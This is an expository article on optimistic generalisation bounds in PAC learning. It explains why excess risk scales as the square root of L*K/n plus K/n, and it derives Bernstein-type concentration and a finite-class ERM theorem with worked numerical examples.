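# Generalisation bounds with a square-root term in the best error and a linear term in complexity over sample size

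## What do these bounds say?

A generalisation bound limits how badly a prediction rule chosen using data can do on new data. In the bounds covered here, an algorithm picks a classifier from a class whose best member has error rate L*, and the error rate of its pick exceeds L* by at most a constant times (√(L*·K/n) + K/n), where n is the number of training examples and K measures the size of the class. As n grows, this bound on the excess error shrinks like 1/√n if the best classifier errs often, and much faster, like 1/n, if it hardly ever errs.

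### The setting

Binary classification is the task of assigning one of two labels to an input. In an example from *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning* (Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026), the input x is a medical scan, and the label y is 1 if the scan shows a certain abnormality and 0 if it does not. A learner is an algorithm that receives n pairs (x, y), drawn independently from an unknown probability distribution, and outputs a classifier, which is a function that assigns a label to every possible input. This is the PAC ("probably approximately correct") framework, which goes back to work by Vapnik and Chervonenkis in the 1970s and by Valiant in 1984.

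The bound applies only when new inputs come from the same distribution as the training data. Seldin (2026), in *Machine Learning*, warns that the accuracy of a language model trained on The Wall Street Journal may change dramatically on Twitter, although both are in English.

The risk L(h) of a classifier h is the probability that it mislabels a fresh example. Its empirical risk L̂(h) is the fraction of the n training examples that it mislabels. The learner can compute L̂(h) but not L(h). If h is chosen before seeing the training examples, L̂(h) behaves like the fraction of heads in n flips of a coin that lands heads with probability L(h). It equals L(h) on average but varies by chance.

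The theory compares a learner with a class of candidate classifiers, or hypotheses, such as all neural networks with a given architecture. The best error L* is the smallest risk in the class, and h* is a hypothesis that attains it. The excess risk of the learner's output ĥ is L(ĥ) − L*. It excludes error from a badly chosen class and includes only the error from having just n examples.

The most natural learner is empirical risk minimisation (ERM), which outputs a hypothesis with the fewest training errors. It can pick a poor hypothesis that did well on the sample by luck. Seldin compares it to choosing an archer for a competition after watching each candidate shoot once. This works tolerably with a few candidates, but if there are a great many poor ones, somebody will probably hit the bull's eye by accident and be chosen over a good archer. In his extreme example, a university has 2n students,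 and the learner must tell from a student's ID number whether the birthday falls on an even or an odd day. The class contains every possible assignment of "even" and "odd" to the students, so one of its members is perfect and L* = 0. ERM fits n randomly sampled students without error. But at least half of the students lie outside the sample, and ERM can only guess their labels, so its expected risk is at least 1/4.

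ERM is a proper learner, meaning that it always returns a member of the class. An improper learner may output any function, such as a majority vote among several hypotheses, but its error is still compared with L*. The freedom to output functions outside the class matters for the sharpest results.

The traditional realizable setting assumes that some hypothesis in the class has zero error, so L* = 0. The agnostic setting, also traditional, assumes nothing about L* and only requires the learner's error to come close to it. L* can be positive even without noisy labels, as in the case Ben-David and colleagues study, where a fixed function determines every label but need not belong to the class.

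### The size of a class

The right measure of size for a class of N hypotheses is ln N, which comes from a union bound over the hypotheses. In the birthday example N = 2²ⁿ, so ln N is about 1.39n. This is more than the number of examples, so the bound is rightly useless there.

Most classes used in practice are infinite, and the usual substitute for ln N is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension d, the largest number of points that the class can label in all possible ways. Simovici, in *The Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension*, gives an example in which each hypothesis is a closed interval on the number line that labels the points inside it 1 and the points outside it 0. Given two points x < y, some interval contains neither, another contains only x, another only y, and another both, so intervals can produce all four labellings. Given three points x < y < z, any interval that contains x and z also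 contains y, so no interval produces the labelling 1, 0, 1. The VC dimension of intervals is therefore 2, even though there are infinitely many of them. Separating lines in the plane have VC dimension 3, and Seldin notes that separating hyperplanes in k-dimensional space have VC dimension k + 1.

A random sample can always be very unrepresentative, so any guarantee has to allow for some probability of failure, δ. The complexity K therefore includes a term ln(1/δ), making it ln N + ln(1/δ) for a finite class and d + ln(1/δ) for an infinite one. This term grows slowly as δ shrinks, adding 4.6 to K when δ is 1 in 100 and 13.8 when it is 1 in a million.

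### The bound

With these definitions the statement is short. For every distribution, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the training sample,

L(ĥ) − L* ≤ c · ( √(L*·K/n) + K/n ),

where c is a constant that does not depend on the distribution, the class, n or δ. The two parts are the square-root term and the linear term. L* sits under the square root because the number of errors that a rarely wrong classifier makes varies little from one sample to the next.

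ERM achieves this bound for finite classes. For infinite classes, its excess risk has extra logarithmic factors, as Hanneke, Larsen and Zhivotovskiy (2024) show in *Revisiting Agnostic PAC Learning*. Mathiasen, Qian and Zhivotovskiy (2026), in *An Optimal Agnostic PAC Algorithm*, removed those factors with an improper learner that needs to know neither L* nor δ. There is also a lower bound with the same two-part form, so the form doesn't just come from how people prove the upper bound. For every learner, some class and some distribution make the excess risk at least a smaller constant times the same expression, with probability at least δ.

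The constant c is 2·10⁸ in the theorem of Mathiasen and colleagues, which also has ln(48/δ) in place of ln(1/δ). With K = 50 and L* = 0, a constant that large keeps the bound above 1, and therefore vacuous, until n passes ten billion. Finite classes have far smaller constants. The numbers that follow set c = 1, so they show how the bound scales but are not guarantees for any particular learner.

### Three regimes

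The two terms are equal when L* = K/n, that is, when h* would make about K mistakes on the training set.

If h* makes fewer than about K training mistakes, the linear term dominates and the excess risk is of order K/n. The fast rate of the realizable setting, where L* = 0, therefore still holds when L* is slightly above zero.

If h* makes many more than K mistakes but L* is still small, the excess is about √(L*·K/n). Relative to L* this is √(K/(n·L*)), which depends on the number of mistakes h* makes per unit of complexity. With K = 50, n = 100,000 and L* = 0.01, h* makes about 1,000 training mistakes, and the square-root term is about 22% of L*.

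When L* is a constant such as 0.2 or 0.4, √L* is also a constant, leaving the familiar agnostic rate √(K/n). Since L* never exceeds 1, ignoring L* gives the same rate, which appears in the table as the worst case.

K = 50 corresponds roughly to a linear rule on 44 numerical inputs, which has VC dimension 45, with a failure probability of about 1 in 100. For n = 100,000, the bound is as follows.

| Best error L* | Square-root term | Linear term | Bound on excess risk | Worst case √(K/n) |
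|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.0005 | 0.0005 | 0.022 |
| 0.0005 | 0.0005 | 0.0005 | 0.0010 | 0.022 |
| 0.01 | 0.0022 | 0.0005 | 0.0027 | 0.022 |
| 0.1 | 0.0071 | 0.0005 | 0.0076 | 0.022 |
| 0.5 | 0.0158 | 0.0005 | 0.0163 | 0.022 |

The row for L* = 0.01 is perhaps the most informative, since a good classifier may have an error of 1%. The worst-case bound on the excess risk there is more than twice L*, which allows a risk above 3%. The two-part bound limits the excess to 0.0027, so the risk is below 1.3%. Reaching the same limit with √(K/n) alone would take about 6.7 million examples, about 67 times as many.

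### From excess risk to sample size

Solving the bound for n shows how many examples are enough for a target excess risk ε. With c = 1, this number is between K(L* + ε)/ε² and K(L* + 2ε)/ε², so K(L* + ε)/ε² is correct to within a factor of two.

Srebro, Sridharan and Tewari (2010), in *Optimistic Rates for Learning with a Smooth Loss*, write the sample size needed to come within ε of the best error L* as a product, (K/ε) · (L* + ε)/ε, up to a logarithm. The first factor is the sample size for the realizable setting. The second is close to 1 when L* is much smaller than ε, equals 2 when they are equal, and becomes large only when ε is well below L*. The 1/ε² rate that textbooks attach to agnostic learning in general therefore applies only in that last case. In the two extreme cases, the formula agrees with the classical results that Ben-David and colleagues cite: a sample size of order d/ε²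 for the agnostic setting and a lower bound of order (d + ln(1/δ))/ε for the realizable one.

Again with K = 50:

| Best error L* | Examples for ε = 0.01 | Examples for ε = 0.001 | Cost of ten times the precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5,000 | 50,000 | 10 times the data |
| 0.01 | 10,000 | 550,000 | 55 times |
| 0.1 | 55,000 | 5,050,000 | 92 times |
| Worst case, K/ε² | 500,000 | 50,000,000 | 100 times |

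At L* = 0.01, the first target needs relatively few samples because ε is as large as L*. The second target is a tenth of L*, so the required sample size is already growing almost quadratically in 1/ε.

### Names for the same bound

Several research communities use bounds of this shape under different names. Hanneke and colleagues call them first-order bounds, a name they associate especially with online learning and optimisation. An online learner has no training sample and predicts round after round. Its regret is its total loss minus the total loss of the best fixed competitor. *Online Learning* (2019) has a section on "L* bounds", where L* is the competitor's cumulative loss, and *Minimax-Optimal Small-Loss Regret in Online Convex Optimization* (2026) uses the name "small-loss". The 2026 paper proves a regret bound of order m + √(m·L*) for a problem on a set of m elements. This is the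 two-part bound in other units. Multiplying √(L*·K/n) + K/n by the number of examples n gives √(K·L*) + K, where L* is now a total instead of a rate.

In reinforcement learning, where an agent chooses actions and incurs costs, these are called "small-cost" bounds. *The Central Role of the Loss Function in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) contrasts them with "small-reward" bounds, whose leading term vanishes when the best achievable reward is near zero. Small-reward bounds are much less interesting, because all policies are equally good if even the best one earns nothing, whereas a poor policy may still incur a high cost when the best one incurs none.

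The name "optimistic rate" comes from Srebro and colleagues, who say in a footnote that they borrowed "optimistic" from Dmitry Panchenko's lecture notes. They do not specify which notes, but the word appears in those of a course he gave at MIT. In Rakhlin and Dong's *Lecture Notes*, which two students in the class prepared, lecture 10 covers a "Pessimistic VC inequality" and lecture 11 an optimistic one. The pessimistic inequality puts the same limit on the gap between a set's probability and its observed frequency for every set in the class. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Optimistic VC inequality*, the text of lecture 11, divides the gap by the square root of the set's probability, which improves the rate for sets of small probability. If the set consists of the examples that a hypothesis gets wrong, its probability is the risk, so the bound on the gap scales with the square root of the risk, as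 in the √L* term of the two-part bound.

Srebro and colleagues also insist on a difference between "optimistic" and "fast". They reserve "fast" for an excess risk of order K/n whatever the value of L*, whereas an optimistic rate keeps the square-root term. The gap is narrower than it looks, because for any a > 0 the optimistic bound implies

L(ĥ) ≤ (1 + a)·L* + C · (1 + 1/a)·K/n

for some constant C (they leave out logarithmic factors). With a = 0.01, the learner's risk approaches 1.01·L* at the fast rate. The last hundredth of L* is what costs the 1/√n, and the factor 1 + 1/a, here 101, grows without limit as a shrinks.

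## Why can a small error rate be estimated more precisely than a large one?

This section considers a single hypothesis h, chosen before the sample is drawn, because the claim that a rarely wrong classifier's number of mistakes varies little from sample to sample concerns one classifier at a time. Let p = L(h) be its risk and p̂ = L̂(h) its empirical risk.

### The variance of a rare error

Let X equal 1 if h mislabels a random example and 0 otherwise. The mean of X is p. The squared distance of X from its mean is (1−p)² with probability p and p² with probability 1−p, so the variance is p(1−p)² + (1−p)p² = p(1−p). This is at most p, and almost equal to p when p is small. It peaks at 1/4 when p = 1/2 and is zero when h is never wrong.

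The empirical risk p̂ is the average of n independent copies of X. Variances of independent quantities add, so p̂ has variance p(1−p)/n and a standard deviation of at most √(p/n). With n = 10,000 and p = 0.5, h makes 5,000 mistakes on average, with a standard deviation of 50. With p = 0.01, it makes 100 on average, with a standard deviation of about 10. Dividing by n gives standard deviations for the error rate of 0.005 and about 0.001.

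As errors become rarer, the estimate becomes more precise in absolute terms but less precise relative to p. A deviation of 50 in 5,000 errors is 1%, but a deviation of 10 in 100 is 10%. Absolute precision matters for the two-part bound because excess risk is a difference between two error rates.

Chebyshev's inequality is the simplest way to turn a standard deviation into a guarantee. It states that p̂ differs from p by ε or more with probability at most p(1−p)/(nε²). For n = 10,000, p = 0.01 and a failure probability δ of 0.05, this allows a deviation of 0.0045. But the allowed deviation grows like 1/√δ as δ shrinks, and for δ = 1 in a million it is 0.995, which is useless. Learning theory needs very small values of δ, because a learner compares many hypotheses and the guarantee must hold for all of them at once. The standard inequalities therefore depend on log(1/δ) instead of 1/δ.

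### What Hoeffding's inequality leaves out

The most common of these is Hoeffding's inequality. For any ε > 0,

P(p − p̂ ≥ ε) ≤ exp(−2nε²),

and the same limit applies to p̂ − p. Setting the right-hand side equal to δ and solving for ε gives an allowed deviation of √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)). There is no p in this expression, so it is the same for a classifier that errs half the time and for one that errs once in a thousand examples.

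The proof shows where p drops out. Let Z be the deviation of a single example, either p − X or X − p depending on the direction of interest. Either way Z has mean zero. For any λ > 0, the average of Z₁, …, Zₙ is at least ε exactly when exp(λ(Z₁ + … + Zₙ)) is at least exp(λnε). Markov's inequality limits the probability that a non-negative quantity reaches a given level to its mean divided by that level. The mean in question is that of a product of n independent factors, which equals the product of their means. Hence

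P(average of Z ≥ ε) ≤ exp(−λnε) · (E[exp(λZ)])ⁿ.

The examples must be independent. Ten thousand copies of one medical scan would contain no more information than a single scan, and the average over them would not approach p.

We still need to bound E[exp(λZ)], the moment generating function of Z. Hoeffding's lemma gives the bound exp(λ²/8) for any mean-zero Z whose values lie in an interval of length 1. With λ = 4ε the exponent becomes −4nε² + 2nε² = −2nε², which gives Hoeffding's inequality. In the proof of the lemma that Seldin presents, the 8 comes from a second derivative that equals p(1−p) at λ = 0 and never exceeds 1/4. The proof replaces this derivative with 1/4 everywhere, so Hoeffding's inequality treats every classifier as if its error rate were 1/2.

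Bousquet, Boucheron and Lugosi, in *Statistical Learning Theory*, describe Hoeffding's bound as an upper bound on the tails by a Gaussian with maximum variance. Maurer and Pontil (2009), in *Empirical Bernstein Bounds and Sample Variance Penalization*, object that it leaves "a uniformly blurred view of the hypothesis class", since the confidence interval has the same width for every hypothesis. *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) introduces Bernstein's inequality to fix the same defect, because the sum should be more concentrated when p is smaller and Hoeffding's bound does not reflect this.

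### Bernstein's inequality

Bernstein's inequality comes from the same argument with a better limit on the moment generating function. Let v be the variance of Z, here p(1−p), and note that Z is never more than 1. The exponential series is

exp(x) = 1 + x + x²/2 + x³/6 + x⁴/24 + …

Its denominators 2, 6, 24, … are at least 2, 2·3, 2·3², …, so for 0 ≤ x < 3 the terms from x²/2 onwards add up to at most the geometric series (x²/2)(1 + x/3 + (x/3)² + …). Put x = λZ with 0 < λ < 3. When Z is positive, Z ≤ 1 allows λ/3 in place of λZ/3 inside the bracket, and the bracket then sums to 1/(1 − λ/3). When Z is negative, exp(x) ≤ 1 + x + x²/2 already holds, and dividing the last term by 1 − λ/3 only makes it larger. So in every case

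exp(λZ) ≤ 1 + λZ + λ²Z² / (2(1 − λ/3)).

Now take the mean of both sides. The term λZ vanishes because Z has mean zero, and Z² has mean v. Since 1 + y ≤ exp(y) for every y,

E[exp(λZ)] ≤ exp( λ²v / (2(1 − λ/3)) ).

For small λ, the exponent is about λ²v/2, compared with λ²/8 in Hoeffding's lemma. The two are equal when v = 1/4, but λ²v/2 is much smaller when errors are rare.

Inserting this in the Markov step gives

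P(average of Z ≥ ε) ≤ exp( −n·[ λε − λ²v / (2(1 − λ/3)) ] ).

The right-hand side equals δ when

ε = ln(1/δ)/(λn) + λv / (2(1 − λ/3)),

and every λ between 0 and 3 gives a valid ε, so the aim is to find the λ that makes ε smallest. Seldin gets there through two technical lemmas that he leaves as exercises, but a substitution is enough. Write 1/λ = 1/3 + s with s > 0. Then λ/(1 − λ/3) is simply 1/s, and

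ε = ln(1/δ)/(3n) + s·ln(1/δ)/n + v/(2s).

The last two terms pull in opposite directions as s changes. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, at s = √(nv/(2·ln(1/δ))), where it comes to √(2v·ln(1/δ)/n). This choice depends on v, n and δ but not on the sample, so it is legitimate to make it in advance. Therefore, with probability at least 1 − δ, the deviation is less than

√(2v·ln(1/δ)/n) + ln(1/δ)/(3n) ≤ √(2p·ln(1/δ)/n) + ln(1/δ)/(3n).

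For a class with a single member, ln N = 0 and the complexity K is ln(1/δ), so the inequality has the same form as the two-part bound, with p in place of L*.

Some authors have 2/3 where this has 1/3. The difference comes from the choice of λ. Kakade, in *Hoeffding, Chernoff, Bennet, and Bernstein Bounds*, takes λ = ε/(v + ε/3), which is not quite optimal but leads to a tidy limit on the tail probability:

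P(average of Z ≥ ε) ≤ exp( −nε² / (2v + 2ε/3) ).

Solving this for ε requires a quadratic equation. Simplifying its solution with √(x + y) ≤ √x + √y doubles the linear term, which hardly matters for most purposes.

### How much the variance is worth

With n = 10,000, p = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, ln(1/δ) is about 3.0. Hoeffding's inequality then bounds the deviation by √(3.0/20,000) = 0.0122. Bernstein's inequality bounds it by about 0.0025, the sum of a square-root term of 0.0024 and a linear term of 0.0001.

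The expected number of mistakes is 100. Bernstein's inequality shows with 95% confidence that the count is above about 75. Hoeffding's inequality only guarantees that the count is at most 122 below 100, which is true of any sample because a count cannot be negative. Reducing Hoeffding's deviation in the error rate to 0.0025 would take about 233,000 examples, 23 times as many.

Maurer and Pontil note that, for large n, the interval that uses the variance v is 2√v times as wide as Hoeffding's. This ratio is 0.2 for p = 0.01 and exactly 1 for p = 0.5. With 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the square-root term at p = 0.5 is 0.0122 in both inequalities, and the additional linear term makes Bernstein's interval slightly wider. Bernstein's interval is narrower for any p below about 0.44.

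| Error p | Standard deviation of p̂ | Hoeffding | Bernstein | Bernstein as a share of p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.0050 | 0.0122 | 0.0123 | 2.5% |
| 0.1 | 0.0030 | 0.0122 | 0.0074 | 7.4% |
| 0.01 | 0.0010 | 0.0122 | 0.0025 | 25% |
| 0.001 | 0.0003 | 0.0122 | 0.0009 | 87% |
| 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.0122 | 0.0003 | 345% |

The Bernstein column uses the exact variance p(1−p). Replacing it with p, as the two-part bound does, makes no visible difference in the lower rows but raises the deviation at p = 0.5 to 0.0174, well above Hoeffding's. This is one reason the constants in the two-part bound are not very informative when L* is large.

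Bernstein's inequality is still not exact. If p̂ followed a Gaussian distribution with the right variance, the allowed deviation for p = 0.01 would be 1.64 standard deviations, or 0.0016, but the inequality allows about 2.5 standard deviations. Most of the gap comes from a factor that the exponential method loses. The article *Bernstein inequality* in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics uses the central limit theorem to show that, at least for large t, the probability of missing the mean by at least t standard deviations in either direction is close to (2/(t√(2π))) exp(−t²/2). Bernstein's inequality has 2 in place of 2/(t√(2π)), and a slightly weaker exponent. The lost factor affects only constants, so the inequality has the right dependence on p and n.

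### Bernstein, Bennett and Hoeffding

Sergei Bernstein's inequality is much older than its use in learning theory. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics article dates it to 1911, while the encyclopedia's biographical entry, *Bernstein, Sergei Natanovich*, traces the name to a 1924 paper. A second paper followed in 1937. Bernstein's original condition was more general than the one above. It required a bound on every moment of the variables, which Savage (1961), in *Probability Inequalities of the Tchebycheff Type*, called the only difficulty in applying the result. The difficulty disappears for variables that cannot be far from their means, such as classification mistakes.

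An example in Savage's survey shows how much a bound can weaken when the variance is unknown. It bounds the probability that the average height of 500 soldiers is more than an inch away from the average of all soldiers, given that every soldier is between 60 and 78 inches tall. Savage assumes the largest possible variance, 81 square inches, which would require half of the soldiers to be 60 inches tall and half 78. Chebyshev's inequality then gives a probability of at most 0.162, and Bernstein's at most 0.11. Hoeffding's inequality, which appeared two years later, gives 0.09 from the same information. But real heights cluster near the average, and if their standard deviation were 3 inches, Bernstein's bound would drop to roughly one in nine million, while Hoeffding's would still be 0.09.

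George Bennett published a sharper version in 1962. It keeps the exact expression exp(λ) − λ − 1 where the derivation above has the fraction λ²/(2(1 − λ/3)). The improvement is small unless the expected number of mistakes is well below one. For p = 0.0001 and n = 10,000, it lowers the allowed deviation from 0.00034 to 0.00033. Bennett's paper is also probably the best discussion of Bernstein's results in English, according to *Bernstein's Inequality in the Bivariate Case* (1973). The two names are no longer used consistently, and the bound that Seldin calls Bernstein's is the one that Maurer and Pontil call Bennett's.

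Wassily Hoeffding's paper followed in 1963. It contains more than the inequality usually named after him, and Maurer and Pontil also cite it for Bennett's bound. Bentkus (2004), in *On Hoeffding's inequalities*, reports that nobody improved on Hoeffding's results until 1995, when Michel Talagrand supplied some of the missing factors.

### Why a linear term remains

The square-root term matches the standard deviation of p̂. The linear term has a different origin, which is that mistakes come in whole numbers.

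In Kakade's form of the inequality, the exponent is −nε²/(2v + 2ε/3). When ε is much smaller than v, the exponent is close to −nε²/(2v), as for a Gaussian with variance v/n. When ε is much larger than v, it is close to −3nε/2, and the probability falls off much more slowly than a Gaussian's would. Bousquet and colleagues call this Poisson behaviour, after the distribution that describes counts of rare events.

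Suppose that p = 0.000006 and n = 10,000, so that h makes 0.06 mistakes on average. For δ = 0.05, the square-root term allows about 0.6 mistakes more than that. But the sample contains at least one mistake with probability 5.8%, and a single mistake is 0.94 above the average. An inequality with only the square-root term would therefore fail with probability 5.8%, which is more than the permitted 5%. The linear term allows about one more mistake, which is enough to make the inequality hold with the required probability.

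This argument concerns samples that make h look worse than it is. In the other direction, where the sample flatters h, the linear term is unnecessary as long as the inequality refers to the true p. Kakade obtains

P(p − p̂ ≥ ε) ≤ exp(−nε²/(2p)),

which allows a deviation of √(2p·ln(1/δ)/n) and nothing more. A short proof uses exp(−λ) ≤ 1 − λ + λ²/2. From this, E[exp(−λX)] = 1 − p(1 − exp(−λ)) is at most exp(−pλ + pλ²/2), so E[exp(λ(p − X))] is at most exp(pλ²/2), and λ = ε/p gives the result.

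An upper bound on the risk still needs a linear term, because the learner sees p̂ and does not know p. A hypothesis with risk p makes no mistakes on n examples with probability (1−p)ⁿ, which is close to exp(−np), and this equals δ when p = ln(1/δ)/n. With 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, that p is 0.0003. Suppose a rule certified a risk of at most 0.0002 whenever a hypothesis made no mistakes on the sample. A hypothesis with p = 0.00025 makes no mistakes on 8% of samples, so the rule would falsely certify it more often than the 5% that δ allows. Therefore no upper bound based on the sample alone can go below about ln(1/δ)/n, even for a hypothesis that makes no mistakes on the sample.

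Kakade's inequality is consistent with this. When p̂ = 0, it reduces to p ≤ √(2p·ln(1/δ)/n), so p is at most 2·ln(1/δ)/n, or 0.0006 in the example, which is within a factor of two of the floor. The square-root term becomes linear because the p under the root is itself of order ln(1/δ)/n.

The same lower limit applies in the realizable setting. When L* = 0, the best hypothesis makes no errors on the sample, but a hypothesis with a risk of order 1/n may well make none either, so the learner cannot use the sample to tell them apart.

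## How does a union bound extend this to many hypotheses?

Bernstein's inequality applies to a hypothesis that does not depend on the sample. ERM uses the sample to choose its hypothesis, so applying the inequality to its output can give a badly wrong bound. Suppose a class contains a million hypotheses, each with a risk of 1%, which make their mistakes independently of one another. Each makes no mistakes on 1,000 examples with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000. About 43 of the million will therefore make no mistakes, and ERM returns one of them. For a single hypothesis fixed in advance that makes no mistakes on 1,000 examples, the guarantee at δ = 0.05 is a risk of at most ln(1/δ)/n = 0.003. The true risk of ERM's choice is 0.01, more than three times that.

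The guarantee still holds for each hypothesis taken alone. It fails on at most 5% of samples, but *Statistical Learning Theory* points out that these may be different samples for different hypotheses. With a million hypotheses, nearly every sample is misleading about some of them, and choosing the hypothesis with the fewest training errors tends to select one of those.

Seldin attributes the problem to a loss of symmetry between training examples and future ones. For a fixed h, swapping a training example with a future one changes nothing on average. But the swap could change which hypothesis ERM returns, so the training error of its output ĥ is not an unbiased estimate of the risk. The bias is downward, because the training error of ĥ is at most that of h*, which equals L* on average, whereas the risk of ĥ is at least L*. Since we don't know beforehand which hypothesis ERM will return, the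 guarantee has to hold for all N hypotheses at once.

### Dividing up the failure probability

The probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities, whether or not the events are independent. If the inequality for a single hypothesis fails with probability at most δ/N for each of N hypotheses, the probability that it fails for at least one of them is at most N·(δ/N) = δ. Replacing δ with δ/N in that inequality therefore makes it hold for all N hypotheses at once with probability at least 1 − δ, and changes ln(1/δ) to ln(N/δ) = ln N + ln(1/δ).

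The union bound replaces ln(1/δ) with ln(N/δ), which grows only logarithmically in N. For N = 1,000,000 and δ = 0.05, the value rises from 3.0 to 16.8, and squaring the number of hypotheses would add only another 13.8. With Chebyshev's inequality, a million hypotheses would make the allowed deviation a thousand times as large. *Statistical Learning Theory* treats ln N as a description length, because it takes log₂ N bits to single out one hypothesis (about 20 for a million) and ln N is 0.69 times that number.

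When L* = 0, the union bound alone gives a fast rate. The argument appears in *Generalising realisability in statistical learning theory under epistemic uncertainty* (2024). A hypothesis whose risk is at least r makes no mistakes on n examples with probability at most (1−r)ⁿ ≤ exp(−rn). The probability that at least one such hypothesis makes no mistakes is at most N·exp(−rn), which equals δ when r = ln(N/δ)/n. Since h* makes no mistakes, neither does ERM's output, so its risk is below r with probability at least 1 − δ. In the opening example r is 0.017, above the true 1%.

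With L* > 0 the best hypothesis usually makes some training mistakes, and this argument breaks down. The deviation inequalities still work. For a single hypothesis, the sample flatters h by at most √(2·L(h)·ln(1/δ)/n), so with probability at least 1 − δ every h in the class satisfies

L(h) − L̂(h) ≤ √( 2·L(h)·ln(N/δ)/n ).

The right-hand side is the standard deviation √(L(h)/n) multiplied by √(2·ln(N/δ)), the number of standard deviations the guarantee must allow for. That number is about 2.4 for one hypothesis and 5.8 for a million. Complexity therefore multiplies the error rate under the root, because the error rate sets the size of a typical fluctuation and ln N determines how much larger than typical a fluctuation the learner may encounter.

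### The theorem for a finite class

Let a = ln(N/δ)/n, which is K/n for a finite class. With probability at least 1 − δ, the output ĥ of ERM satisfies

L(ĥ) − L* ≤ 4·√(L*·a) + (10/3)·a.

The proof compares each hypothesis h with h* example by example. Let D be 1 on an example that h mislabels and h* labels correctly, −1 in the opposite case, and 0 otherwise. The expected value of D is the excess risk of h, Δ(h) = L(h) − L*. The average of D over the sample is L̂(h) − L̂(h*).

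Next comes the variance of D, which is at most the mean of D². D² equals 1 when exactly one of the two hypotheses errs, and with only two labels this happens exactly when they disagree. So the variance is at most P(h ≠ h*). Wherever they disagree, one of them is wrong, and therefore

P(h ≠ h*) ≤ L(h) + L* = Δ(h) + 2L*.

Yan's *Chapter 6 Fast rate under margin condition* treats the noiseless case, where h* reproduces every label. Then D is never −1, and P(h ≠ h*) equals Δ(h).

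Bernstein's inequality now applies to Z = Δ(h) − D. This can be as large as 2, whereas the deviation of a single error indicator never exceeds 1, so the linear term doubles. With failure probability δ/N for each h,

Δ(h) − (L̂(h) − L̂(h*)) ≤ √( 2·(Δ(h) + 2L*)·a ) + (2/3)·a.

The proof of Bernstein's inequality has a free parameter λ whose best value depends on the variance, and so on h. In *PAC-Bayes Mini-tutorial*, van Erven (2014) shows that optimising such a parameter separately for every hypothesis in a countable class does not loosen the bound. Each h can have its own λ, chosen before anyone sees the data, because the union bound treats the hypotheses one at a time.

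The N failure probabilities add up to δ, so with probability at least 1 − δ the inequality holds for every h, including ĥ. ERM guarantees that L̂(ĥ) ≤ L̂(h*), so the bracket on the left is zero or negative for ĥ. Writing Δ for Δ(ĥ),

Δ ≤ √( 2·(Δ + 2L*)·a ) + (2/3)·a.

The proof uses ERM only in this step, and it also works for any rule whose output makes no more training mistakes than h*.

Bounding the deviations of ĥ and h* separately gives a result with the same two-part form, but bounding their difference lets mistakes common to both hypotheses cancel. Suppose that 20% of the labels are wrong at random and that h disagrees with h* on 1% of inputs. The variance of each error indicator is about 0.16, but the variance of their difference D is at most 0.01. Replacing P(h ≠ h*) with Δ(h) + 2L*, which is at least 0.4 here, loses this gain, but it lets the theorem hold without any assumption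 about the noise.

### Solving for the excess risk

The unknown Δ is on both sides of the last inequality. The square root of a sum is at most the sum of the square roots, so the root is at most √(2aΔ) + 2√(L*·a). The geometric mean of Δ and 2a is at most their arithmetic mean, so √(2aΔ) ≤ Δ/2 + a. Together these give

Δ ≤ Δ/2 + 2√(L*·a) + (5/3)·a,

and subtracting Δ/2 and doubling yields the theorem.

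The coefficient 10/3 on a is the sum of 4/3 from the linear term of Bernstein's inequality and 2 from solving the inequality for the error. The 2 arises the same way as it did for a single hypothesis that makes no training mistakes.

Repeated substitution shows how a square root turns into a linear term. If L* = 0, N = 1,000,000, n = 100,000 and δ = 0.05, then a = 0.000168. Substituting the initial bound Δ ≤ 1 into the right-hand side gives Δ ≤ 0.018, roughly the slow rate. A hypothesis with excess error at most 0.018 disagrees with h* on at most 1.8% of inputs, so its variance is also at most 0.018. Substituting 0.018 into the right-hand side gives Δ ≤ 0.0026. Further rounds give 0.0010 and 0.0007, and the sequence converges to 0.00054, or about 3.2a.

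Srebro and colleagues use a general rule for inequalities of this kind. For non-negative A, B and C,

A ≤ B + C·√A implies A ≤ B + C² + C·√B.

The left-hand inequality is quadratic in √A and implies √A ≤ (C + √(C² + 4B))/2, which is at most C + √B. Substituting this bound into B + C·√A proves the rule.

Applied to A = Δ + 2L*, with B = 2L* + (2/3)a and C = √(2a), the rule gives a better constant than the theorem:

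Δ ≤ 2·√(L*·a) + 3.9·a.

### A worked example, and where Hoeffding wins

*Statistical Learning Theory* uses Hoeffding's inequality instead of Bernstein's and bounds the excess risk of ERM by 2√(ln(2N/δ)/(2n)). For the same N, n and δ as before, this bound is 0.019 regardless of L*.

| Best error L* | 4√(L*·a) + (10/3)a | 2√(L*·a) + 3.9a | Hoeffding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0006 | 0.0007 | 0.019 |
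| 0.01 | 0.0057 | 0.0032 | 0.019 |
| 0.2 | 0.024 | 0.012 | 0.019 |

At L* = 0, the direct argument for the realizable case gives a bound of 0.00017, which is tighter than any of these. At L* = 0.01, Hoeffding's inequality bounds the risk by 2.9%, compared with 1.6% for the theorem and 1.3% for its sharper version.

At L* = 0.2 Hoeffding's bound beats the theorem, but only because of constants. The step √(2aΔ) ≤ Δ/2 + a doubled every other term, including the square-root term, where Δ hardly matters. The sharper version avoids this doubling and beats Hoeffding's bound until L* is about 0.48. The advantage has to end near there because D lies between −1 and 1, so its variance is at most 1, and the variance estimate Δ + 2L* already reaches 1 at L* = 1/2.

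Seldin notes that finite classes arise whenever somebody uses a validation set to choose among models already trained on other data. Suppose we have 20 candidate networks, the best with an error of 2%, and a validation set of 10,000 examples. Then ln(N/δ) is 6.0, and the sharper version bounds the excess risk of the network with the fewest validation errors by 0.009. Hoeffding's bound is 0.037, nearly twice the error of the best network.

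### The multiplicative form

For any ε > 0, the same inequality between means gives 2√(L*·a) ≤ ε·L* + a/ε. The sharper version of the theorem then becomes

L(ĥ) ≤ (1 + ε)·L* + (1/ε + 3.9)·a.

Optimistic rates in general imply a bound of this form, and here the constants are explicit. This step is deterministic, so the bound holds for every ε simultaneously. The best choice, ε = √(a/L*), recovers the two-part bound exactly. Setting ε = 1 gives L(ĥ) ≤ 2L* + 4.9a.

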